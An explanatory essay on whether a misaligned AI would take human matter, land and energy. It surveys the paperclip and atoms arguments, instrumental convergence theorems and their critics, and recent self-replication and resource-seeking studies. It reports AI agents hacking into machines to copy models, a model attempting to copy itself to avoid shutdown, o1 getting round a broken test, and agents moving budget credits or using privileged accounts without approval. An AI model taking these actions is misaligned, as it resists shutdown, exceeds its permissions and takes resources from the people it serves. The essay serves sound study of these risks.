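# Whether advanced AI would consume human matter and infrastructure

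## The claim, its origin and its terms

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI believe that a powerful enough system could destroy humanity without malice. People need food, water, sunlight, electricity and a fairly narrow temperature range. A machine whose goal required the same energy and materials, and which had the power to take them, could kill people much as a construction firm kills the insects on a building site. The idea matters in debates about AI because, if the argument works, a system only has to be very capable and have the wrong goal to be this dangerous.

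The best-known wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that such an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you ...". The line appears in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he had drafted by 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). It comes at the end of a longer argument there, but people quote it alone so often that it can seem to be a complete argument.

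### What comes before the atoms

Yudkowsky's remark about atoms follows a scenario in which the AI has already prevailed over humans. He imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. It works out how proteins fold, has a laboratory make custom proteins and send them by courier, and uses them as crude machinery to build better machinery. It eventually achieves molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build objects by placing individual molecules. Yudkowsky guesses that this might take a week, which such a mind would experience as about 19,500 years. He says this is only the scenario he thought of, and that a smarter mind would presumably think of a better one.

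An AI with this technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and nobody could stop it. It would not need robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky claims that the rearrangement would kill us unless the AI specifically considered its effects on living things and people when choosing it. He follows this claim with the line about the atoms.

The remark describes the aftermath of a takeover, in which misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims differ from what their developers intended) have gained effectively all power over human civilisation. It doesn't explain how they gained that power, and Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that the AI wanted human atoms in particular. An AI that can take planets apart has no reason to spare the people on them. He deliberately assumes that the AI has absolute power. He calls this assumption conservative in the engineer's sense, because a design that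 would hurt people if given unlimited power has something wrong with it. The assumption is sensible for testing a design but a weak basis for a forecast, because a forecaster has to estimate how likely the unlimited power is.

Yudkowsky later made a stronger version of the claim. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to him on a blog, reproduces a list of propositions that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One is that an AI bent on making paperclips could use your atoms to make them, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. In 2008 he claimed only that the AI could use your atoms. The later version adds that the AI gives up a little by leaving each person alive. But almost anything an agent leaves unused has an opportunity cost, and people routinely accept small ones, such as a spare room or an overgrown corner of the garden. Someone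 still has to show that this one is large enough for the AI to act on.

Caplan did at least partly concede the previous proposition on the list, agreeing that AIs are not "automatically nice". Philosophers call this idea the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it, with some caveats, as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The rest of the argument depends on something like this thesis, because a machine that became kinder as it became more intelligent would look after people of its own accord.

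### Three claims in one sentence

Readers have taken at least three different predictions from Yudkowsky's line, and it helps to give them names:

- **The body claim:** an AI would use human bodies as raw material.
- **The habitat claim:** an AI would take or ruin what people live on, such as farmland, sunlight, power stations or a tolerable climate.
- **The copying claim:** an AI would turn the matter around it into copies of itself.

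Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an AI that collected sunlight before it reached the fields would starve everyone without consuming their bodies.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave the clearest early statement of the habitat claim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. They worry that AIs may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive, and they dismiss as science fiction the idea that machines would rebel because they resent their low status. In their example, superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and autonomous robots harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Human survival becomes unlikely if the AIs can find uses for that energy that serve their goals better than keeping people alive does. The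 example involves neither the atoms in human bodies nor molecular nanotechnology. But it depends heavily on the AIs taking all the energy, since people could live on a small remainder if the AIs left one where people are.

The copying claim comes instead from writing on replicators, machines that build working copies of themselves from materials around them, and especially from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Engines of Creation* is the source of the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic replicators consume the living world. Such a replicator copies itself because its builders designed it to, and it needs no intelligence or plan.

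In the two famous thought experiments about AI, the machine turns matter into whatever serves its goal, and that goal isn't to make more machines.

In one version, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The AI needs computing power, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, exterminating humanity in the process. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives this version. Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, but the evidence is thin. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him, and that his phrasing was slightly different.

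There is better evidence for a version about chess. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes a recollection by Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalled Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. Drexler published this in 2015, some 25 years after the conversation, so the exact wording may not be accurate. Minsky's own printed warning, in a 1983 afterword to a story by Vernor Vinge, is older and somewhat different. He feared that people would build goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful, and that a small design error would let the programs put their goals ahead of ours. The passage Muehlhauser quotes does not mention matter or energy.

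In 2001, Yudkowsky did not think that a friendly AI would cause the catastrophe in the Riemann story by oversight. He argued that a system clever enough to convert the solar system would also notice that doing so hurts the people who wanted the proof. If such blunders were a serious problem, developers would also see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory first. The other way he thought the catastrophe could happen was if designers made the proof itself the AI's top goal, perhaps its only one. The AI would then knowingly cause people's deaths, because nothing in its goal would count against them.

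The paperclips come from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. He first uses them to show that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later he supposes that well-meaning programmers build such a machine by mistake, and it starts turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom doesn't mention human bodies. People in this scenario presumably die because the planet has become a factory, which is the habitat claim. The proposition on Caplan's page combines the paperclips with the 2008 statement about atoms, so it includes the body claim too.

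Copying plays a supporting role in these works. Bostrom points out that software minds are cheap to copy once the hardware exists, and he lists self-reproducing space probes among the technologies that a superintelligence might develop, but he connects neither with the paperclips. In Yudkowsky's chapter, atoms are a ready supply of parts with which the nanotechnology can multiply, but the nanotechnology is equipment that the AI multiplies as a means to an end. The 2010 paper comes closest to the copying claim. According to the paper, AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure would have values that maximise reproduction, and would rather spend resources on that than on supporting humans. This requires a history in which many AIs compete and those most inclined to copy themselves leave the most descendants. A single AI built to prove theorems has no such history, and would make copies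 only for as long as they helped with theorems.

### Indifference, hostility and rivalry

Suppose a family builds a house on a plot with an anthill, and the digger destroys the nest and kills the colony. If nobody thought about the ants, the family acted from indifference, meaning they gave no weight to whether the ants lived. Hostility would mean wanting the ants harmed for its own sake, like a child who burns them with a magnifying glass for fun. The house and the nest are in resource rivalry because both need the same ground, and one's use of it leaves less for the other.

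A year later some ants get into the kitchen, and the family puts down poison. Now the killing is deliberate, but it may still come from indifference. The family wants a clean kitchen and would leave the ants alone if they stayed outdoors. An AI that was indifferent to people might also kill them on purpose, as a means to something else. Evidence that it had planned a killing would therefore not show that it hated anyone, and learning that it hated no one would give people little reassurance.

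People have for years illustrated the danger with an anthill destroyed by construction, which is a poor analogy in several ways. The colony dies, but ants as a whole do fine because people build on a small part of the land. The ants would go extinct only if the builder wanted every plot on Earth. The builder also wants the ground and has no use for the ants' bodies, so the analogy doesn't support the claim that AI would consume human matter.

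Ants can't switch off the digger or build a rival one, but people might well switch off an AI or build a rival to it. This gives an AI a reason to take people into account that no builder has with ants, and it could lead the AI either to strike first or to avoid a fight. The family also doesn't depend on the ants for anything, while any AI that runs on today's infrastructure depends on people to keep the power stations going and make the chips. Finally, developers at least try to shape an AI's values, however successfully, while ants had no part in shaping human values.

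### The argument in steps

Without the imagery, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI wants more resources than it has.
2. It can take them, whatever people do to prevent it.
3. People depend on the same resources, or are themselves among them.
4. The AI has no sufficient reason to spare people.
5. Therefore people die.

"Wants" here implies no feelings. It means only that the AI reliably acts to get the thing.

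The usual support for the first premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources. But the premise must also specify how much an AI would want. An AI that wants one more data centre wants more resources, and most people would never notice. The conclusion that people die follows only if the AI wants some of the resources people live on, and the stronger conclusion that everyone dies follows only if it wants nearly all of them.

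Yudkowsky's chapter assumes the second premise. Bostrom nearly did too, since he thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it from reaching its goal. A reader who doubts that an AI could get into such a position can accept everything Yudkowsky says about atoms and still reject the conclusion. The third premise is easy to defend for sunlight and farmland but harder to defend for human bodies, because the AI would need to gain more from the material than it uses up in collecting it.

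Most of the difficulty comes from the word "sufficient". An indifferent AI would not spare people out of care for them, but it might still keep them alive because it needs their work or fears what they would do in a fight. Conversely, an AI that cared about people a little might still let them die if sparing them meant giving up a great deal. So indifference is not the same as the fourth premise, and someone who has established indifference must still show that people are of no use to the AI and no danger to it. Yudkowsky and colleagues frame their version as a comparison between how much the energy would serve the AIs' goals and how much supporting human life would. That seems the right form, though they give no figures for either side.

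The argument has changed little. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a recent version of it on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The host, Spencer Greenberg, had summed up the worry as powerful minds without good values that might do things that harm us greatly, perhaps kill us. Soares wanted a stronger statement. He said that if AIs don't care about you at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This is the habitat claim without any mention of bodies or copies, and its two conditions are roughly the first premise and the indifferent part of the fourth. Soares doesn't state here that AIs would be able to take the resources, but elsewhere in the conversation he assumes they are far smarter than people. "Tend to" is weaker than the wording of the numbered argument, and probably more accurate,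 since it allows for an AI that happens to have some use for us.

Popular accounts of the danger often leave out resources. When warnings from Anthropic researchers made the news in September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the feared routes: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a rogue system that copies itself and resists being switched off. It doesn't describe an AI needing anyone's land, energy or atoms. There is little conflict between such accounts and the claim about resources, because competition for resources is a possible motive for using a weapon. An engineered virus could serve an AI that wanted the farmland, an AI that feared people would shut it down, or a terrorist with no interest in resources.

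## Why an agent with almost any goal might want more resources

The argument's first premise is that an AI wants more resources than it has. People who defend this premise don't think anyone would have to build the desire in. They expect an AI to seek energy, materials and computing power whatever its goal, because these help with almost anything an agent might be trying to do.

### From chess to bank robbery

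In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. By drives he means tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) sets out the reasoning more fully. More computing power would help the robot find better moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. So it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal gives it no reason not to. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it takes them early, and rivals won't get to them first. If others own what it needs, Omohundro expects it to get those things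 by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument doesn't establish which of these an AI would choose, since that depends on what it would have to give up or risk for each, which is often little in the case of trade.

Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that, like his robot, plan their actions in the real world, where they could get more hardware. Real chess programs don't plan this way. Stockfish, for example, searches through legal chess moves, none of which would get it more resources. This gives some support to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), which dismisses the whole idea. The restriction is a real one, though many developers are trying to build systems that plan in the real world.

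Omohundro also expects self-improving AIs to end up like the ideal agents of economics, which give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. His reason, given in a talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), is that agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel. Bostrom is less sure that every such inconsistency matters, since an agent loses little by keeping one if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. Even if Omohundro is right, an agent could have perfectly consistent preferences and want only 32 paperclips.

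The term instrumental convergence comes from Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument. He calls a means convergent if having it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do with their tax returns.

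Bostrom also rejects the idea that a superintelligence might settle for modest resources. People often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status, so a machine with no society to impress might want only enough computing power to run its own mind. Bostrom replies that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, including backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. More resources would also become easier to acquire. Once the AI could build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could in time bring in the resources of a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit might justify the effort.

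The same passage describes agents that would not behave like this. An agent that can't easily gather resources or turn them into useful equipment may do better to use what it already has to pursue its goal. An agent with similarly powerful rivals may find that they have taken everything within reach. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change the agent's plans. An AI in the near future would probably start out much closer to these cases than to the one with the probes, because people already own nearly everything on Earth and can defend much of it.

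### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated to it. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

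The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. If people live in such a region, the agent acts there only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define what they call a cheap lunch. This is a plan for one region that may need some resources to get going, always gives back at least what the agent put in, and at some point produces something new. Their example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and repays it later. (Strictly, their definition requires every single step to return what it used, so a panel fits only if one step covers the whole payback period.)

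"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves three theorems about an agent's best plans. The first concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. If the agent can get more resources out of the region than it puts in, without disturbing its best plan for everywhere else, then at least one of its best plans extracts resources from the region, though another that leaves the region alone may be equally good. The second theorem shows that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region. The third extends this result to an agent that cares about the region a little, provided that what it gains elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

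A small example shows when an AI that is indifferent to people would take their resources. Suppose it cares only about how many paperclips it makes outside the region where people live. It has 20 units of resources, and each unit makes one paperclip. Taking the people's region yields 10 more units. If taking the region uses up 3 units, the AI can make 27 paperclips instead of 20, so it takes the region. If taking it uses up 12, the AI can make only 18, so it leaves the region alone.

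The table varies this invented example. Its figures are the value of each choice to the AI, measured in clips.

| Situation | Takes the region | Leaves it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking costs 3 | 27 | 20 | Take |
| Taking costs 12 | 18 | 20 | Leave |
| Taking costs 3, but the AI values leaving people alone as much as 5 clips | 27 | 25 | Take |
| Taking costs 3, but the AI values leaving people alone as much as 8 clips | 27 | 28 | Leave |
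| Taking costs 3, with a 30% chance that people destroy the AI and its clips | 18.9 | 20 | Leave |
| Taking costs 3, but people would supply 8 units net through trade | 27 | 28 | Leave |
| Taking costs 3, but the AI has no use for more than 20 clips | 20 | 20 | Tie |

Even when taking the resources uses up only 3 units, the AI should hold back if it thinks people have more than about a 26% chance (7 divided by 27) of fighting back and destroying it and everything it has made. An AI that would use up 12 units today might use up only 3 once it has better machines, so its leaving people alone now is weak evidence about what it will do later.

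MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), says that a very capable agent will almost always try to take resources from a region it doesn't care about, provided it gains more than it uses up in getting them.

The theorems show only that the agent extracts something from the region where people live, and a few solar panels in a desert would count. To conclude that the agent would strip the region, one has to apply the same reasoning repeatedly, until nothing left is worth the effort of taking.

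In a toy example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, an agent does strip a region completely. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region but one, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently destroys the bit, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the other regions start with enough zeros to flip, the agent burns every bit in the neglected region, or all but one. An agent that gives the region a small weight still burns all the bits there. One that gives it a large weight sets many of them to 1 and burns the rest, which might be no better for the inhabitants. But the example assumes that burning bits takes no energy and that nobody resists, and it can't show that taking resources would be as easy on Earth.

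Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that taking resources on Earth would give an AI a clear net gain, because the biosphere is rich in energy and even people extract a surplus from it. They also argue that the greater resources in space wouldn't lead an AI to leave Earth alone, since an agent that can gain from both places has no need to choose between them. This holds in their model, where the agent can act in every region at each step. A real AI with a limited number of robots would have to choose where to send them first, and it might well start with the asteroids. That would give people more time, perhaps a lot more, but it wouldn't protect them once the AI had robots to spare.

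Other simplifications matter more. In the model, extra resources never do any harm, whereas real stockpiles need guarding and maintenance. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so modellers must add by hand, as a cost, anything the AI would lose by wrecking human industry. The model treats other agents only as part of the environment, and the AI can predict their behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their agent is close to omniscient and the model isn't suited to working out when a more limited agent would start behaving this way.

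### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The region model assumes that more resources are useful and shows what follows. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines the more basic question of whether most goals favour the same kinds of action.

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe an agent's situation in AI research. It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses among actions that lead, possibly with some randomness, to other states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. It is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

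Suppose the agent stands at a fork. Going left leads only to ending A, while going right lets it choose between endings B and C. It will stay in whichever ending it reaches, and it cares about the long run. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the endings in six ways. Four of these put the highest reward at B or C, so going right is optimal for two thirds of these reward functions. This is because swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours going right, and so does swapping the rewards of A and C.

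Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, certain symmetries are enough to make keeping options open optimal under most reward functions. People worry about how this applies to shutdown. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to many, staying on is optimal under most reward functions.

Their measure of power builds on the same idea. An agent's power in a state is roughly the reward it could expect to earn from there if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. The second agent has more power by this measure, even though it owns no more than the first.

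The proof makes assumptions that matter for the claim about human resources. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, which no trained system does. The agent must also give weight to future rewards. If it considers only the next reward, and each state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, it is equally likely to go left or right at a fork like this one. "Most" goals means most ways of attaching rewards to states, including a huge number that no developer would train for. Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

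*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the first of those assumptions. It extends the results to any decision-maker that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings, including many that are far from optimal. It concludes that most settings lead to power-seeking, but someone still has to show that training would produce one of those settings.

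Applying either set of results to resources such as land or electricity requires the further assumption that an agent with more resources can reach more outcomes. This is usually true of resources the agent already has, but less obviously true of resources that someone else will fight to keep, because a war can close off options as well as open them.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Critics have mostly attacked the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* splits the thesis into two claims, that many kinds of agents will find power useful for their goals and that they will therefore pursue it. One can accept the first claim without the second. A law degree would help with many of the things people want, but most people never get one because it takes years and they have other things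 to do.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes a version that strong. He examines an informal argument from misalignment and then the theorems, mainly those of Turner and colleagues. His criticism of the theorems seems right. A proof that most reward functions favour staying on does not show how hard an AI would work to stay on, let alone whether it would seize a continent's farmland to do so. But Thorstad concludes only that the defences fall short, which leaves open the possibility that an AI would seek resources on that scale.

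Another philosopher, Gallow, reached a related result in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that randomly picked desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but wouldn't guarantee any. The larger the bias, the less reassuring this is. At the fork with three endings, two thirds of the reward functions favour going right. If going right led to 99 endings and going left to one, 99% would favour going right, which is close to a guarantee in practice. So Gallow's point is strongest where an AI's choices differ only modestly in what they make possible, and weakest where one choice ends with the AI switched off.

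*The Veto Variable* defends a claim about AIs and human override that doesn't depend on averaging over goals, but it concedes to critics that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In the paperclip example, the theorems give a reason to think the 10 units are worth having, but they can't establish whether getting them would use up 3 or 12.

The word "most" is also a problem, because its meaning depends on how goals are counted. Turner and colleagues count them by shuffling rewards among states. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, instead calls a strategy convergent if the best plans for most "compactly describable" goals would use it. Developers train systems on tasks that customers will pay for, so the resulting goals may be strange, but they aren't a random sample from either collection.

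Power can be hard to compare without knowing an agent's goals. A fishing boat and a medical licence make different things possible, and neither gives more power in general. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their measure of power depends on which goals one averages over, and for an agent whose only goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Comparison is easier when much more power is at stake. An agent that controlled every factory and power station on Earth could do nearly everything a fisherman or a doctor can do, and much more. So convergence predicts most about an AI with a realistic chance of overwhelming power, and much less about one weighing small advantages.

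*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for such reasoning in a language model at different stages of its training, says that the safety concern remains despite the philosophical critiques, but that they change what the evidence has to establish. This is fair, because anyone predicting that a particular AI will take resources from people needs to know something about its goal and circumstances.

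### AIs that have had enough

Some goals don't seem to need much. An AI might want exactly 32 paperclips, or care about a single building, or want only to finish one calculation. An AI whose goal was to use as little energy as possible would have a reason to take less.

Bostrom argues that a limited goal restrains an AI's use of resources less than it appears to. An AI that wants 32 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made 32 good ones. It can recount them, test the wire, and build more instruments to check the tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and checking has no downside it cares about, it keeps acquiring resources for more checks. Similarly, an AI that cares about only one small volume of space could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences around that volume and computers to plan its use.

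The "no relevant cost" condition makes this much less threatening than it first sounds. Suppose the AI is already 99.9999% sure that it has the paperclips it wants. More checking can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If seizing a city to build instruments carries even a 0.1% risk that the clips will be destroyed in the fighting, the expected loss is about a thousand times the largest possible gain. Bounded goals don't remove the incentive to take things, but they make it so small that a slight drawback can outweigh it. The AI would still have a motive to deal with anyone who seemed likely to destroy the clips, but that motive is to remove a threat rather than to acquire resources.

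Impatience can similarly keep an agent from expanding. Bostrom notes that discounting the future wouldn't make an agent stop expanding after some date, because it would discount the resources a later expedition uses as well as those it returns. But if an agent halves the value of everything for each year's delay, a return of 10 units of resources in two years is worth only 2.5 units to it now. It will therefore decline an expedition that uses 3 units to get that return, and it will make the same choice every year.

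Unlike these AIs, which all try to do as well as possible by their own goals, a satisficer carries out any plan that passes a certain threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested such agents in 1956. A satisficer that needs 20 paperclips and has 20 units of resources can make the clips and stop.

In a 2024 thread, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives several replies to people who hope for easygoing superintelligences.

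One reply is that training teaches AIs to persist, because developers want them to solve hard problems, such as curing cancer, and reward attempts that succeed. The AI learns to notice its errors, back up and try another route, and Yudkowsky thinks that an AI trained this way "goes hard" in general. He cites OpenAI's model o1, which got round a broken security test by restarting the target so that it printed the answer. He also points out that the chess program Stockfish tries to keep every pawn without having any passion for chess, and that a version that gave away a pawn or two wouldn't be simpler to build.

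This is a good reason to expect persistence, and persistence makes an AI harder to stop. But it doesn't show that an AI's goal has no upper limit. Stockfish tries to win every pawn it can, but it doesn't seek anything beyond the game. Similarly, o1's task was over once it had the answer. An AI that worked just as hard at curing one disease might use an alarming amount of laboratory space, and people would have good reason to worry about its methods, but a finished cure would be a natural place to stop. So training for hard problems supports the premise mainly when the problem is enormous or has no clear end, like making a company as profitable as possible.

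Yudkowsky next replies that an easily satisfied AI might build one that isn't, just as a lazy person might find it easiest to have tireless genies as servants. An AI that only needs to pass a threshold could do so by creating a successor that maximises the same thing without limit, or by rewriting itself into such a maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had the same worry, and called building such an agent a "surefire way" to satisfice.

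This argument shows only that a satisficer's goal permits it to build a maximiser. If many plans meet the threshold, including making 20 paperclips and stopping, the outcome depends on how the AI searches through them. Building a powerful successor is also hard and risky. The first AI would have to make sure that the successor shared its goal, a problem human developers have not solved. An AI looking for an easy way to meet a low threshold might well avoid that. The argument is much stronger against relying on satisficing alone for safety, because the threshold doesn't rule out the dangerous plan. A very high threshold, such as curing every disease, would also leave far fewer modest plans to choose from.

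Many possible AIs might be content with little, and the strongest reply seems to be that developers will keep going until they have one that isn't. This reply needs no theory of how AIs think. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Some people retire after their first million, but that doesn't prevent others, like Elon Musk, from continuing. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would carry on.

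Commercial selection probably does work against AIs that do very little. But customers pay for useful work, so developers also have reason to discard an AI that takes over a neighbour's power station. The pressure is therefore towards systems that do a lot of what they are told. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that some of these systems will want far more than their tasks require and that developers won't notice in time. This might happen, especially if an AI behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise. Such an AI would also have to prevail over any AIs that want less, which could be numerous and might side with people against it.

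He also makes a more technical argument. Training may leave an AI with perhaps a hundred different wants, and he thinks at least one is likely to concern so much of the world that a little more energy would always help satisfy it. For illustration, if each of 100 wants had an independent 5% chance of being like this, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. Wants that came out of the same training would hardly be independent, so the real figure could be much lower. The AI might also have some concern for people, but that alone wouldn't keep them safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI to interfere heavily in any region it has preferences about, so it would have to want something close to what the people themselves want.

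The premise therefore requires a capable AI whose goal still benefits from extra resources by the time it reaches the ones people live on. The AI must also expect to gain more from taking those resources than it would lose through the work, the delay, the lost trade and the risk of losing a fight.

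## What present AI systems do about resources and copying

The theory explains why an AI would have reasons to take resources, but it can't predict how far a real system would go to get them. Some evidence now comes from language models that developers run as agents, which work on a computer for hours or days by issuing commands and reading the results. A few agents have taken computing power or broken into other people's systems when nobody told them to. Researchers have also tested whether agents can copy themselves from one machine to another.

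### Knowing how to copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers set during training. To make a working copy, an agent has to obtain the weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, move the file there and start it. This is far easier than physical replication, since the agent doesn't have to build anything. But every copy occupies hardware that somebody owns and probably wants for something else.

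RepliBench, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, separately tests the steps of self-replication, including acquiring resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, and staying in operation afterwards. The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But to replicate, an agent has to complete the steps one after another. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

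Results also depend on what counts as a copy. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, treats copying a local file as self-replication, although it ranks copying to a second machine as harder and riskier. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 pairings of model and task (65%). That figure combines easy and hard tasks, so it isn't the rate at which models reached new machines.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a vulnerable computer on a network and set up a running model there, along with the software and instructions that made it an agent. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded in 33% of attempts using a single graphics processor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4 and none for GPT-5. A successful copy could go on to attack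 the next machine.

The 81% is for Opus 4.6 installing Qwen's weights, not its own. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so an agent running on Opus would first have to steal them to copy itself. Only the Qwen results show a model copying its own weights.

Copying is also harder outside a test network. The cybersecurity expert O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that the test machines contained deliberately placed vulnerabilities, and that malware has copied itself between computers for decades. Another expert, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the ability probably less urgent for now than ordinary threats such as ransomware and stolen passwords. Unlike a traditional computer virus, which is tiny and runs on almost anything, a capable language model takes up many gigabytes and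 needs an expensive processor, whose owner may well notice that it has slowed down.

These tests instructed models to copy themselves, so they do not show whether a model would choose to do so. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose, and counts self-replication benchmarks as evidence only of capability. Futurism also mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. This is closer to a choice, although the simulation provided both the threat and the other drive. None of these results shows a model deciding to spread to other computers during ordinary work.

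### What models write and what they do

Yufei He and colleagues named *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) after Bostrom's thought experiment. They studied whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark has 76 written scenarios in six categories. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), these include shutdown evasion, hacking and self-replication. The model writes an answer, and a second model judges whether it contains such behaviour.

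A benchmark like this measures what models write when someone describes a tempting situation. Some of the prompts are also rather leading. In one, the AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks it to describe any steps humans might not notice. A model that simply answers the question could look deceptive.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies the same benchmark to OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training. The judge counted 25% of answers as instrumental at the first stage tested, 46% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and 12% at the end. Part of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% at the start to 22% at the end.

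So reinforcement learning doesn't always increase this behaviour. But the OLMo training rewarded correct answers to problems such as mathematics and coding, where taking over another computer would seldom help. The exact figures are also unreliable. When a second judge scored the same answers, the two judges agreed on 69% of them on average and on only 55% at the peak, which is little better than chance.

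Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues observed what agents did in seven simulated office jobs. In one job, a team's budget for cloud services is running out. The agent can cut back the services and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to submit a computing task before a deadline and could use a more privileged account than the one it was assigned. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each job, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took such shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

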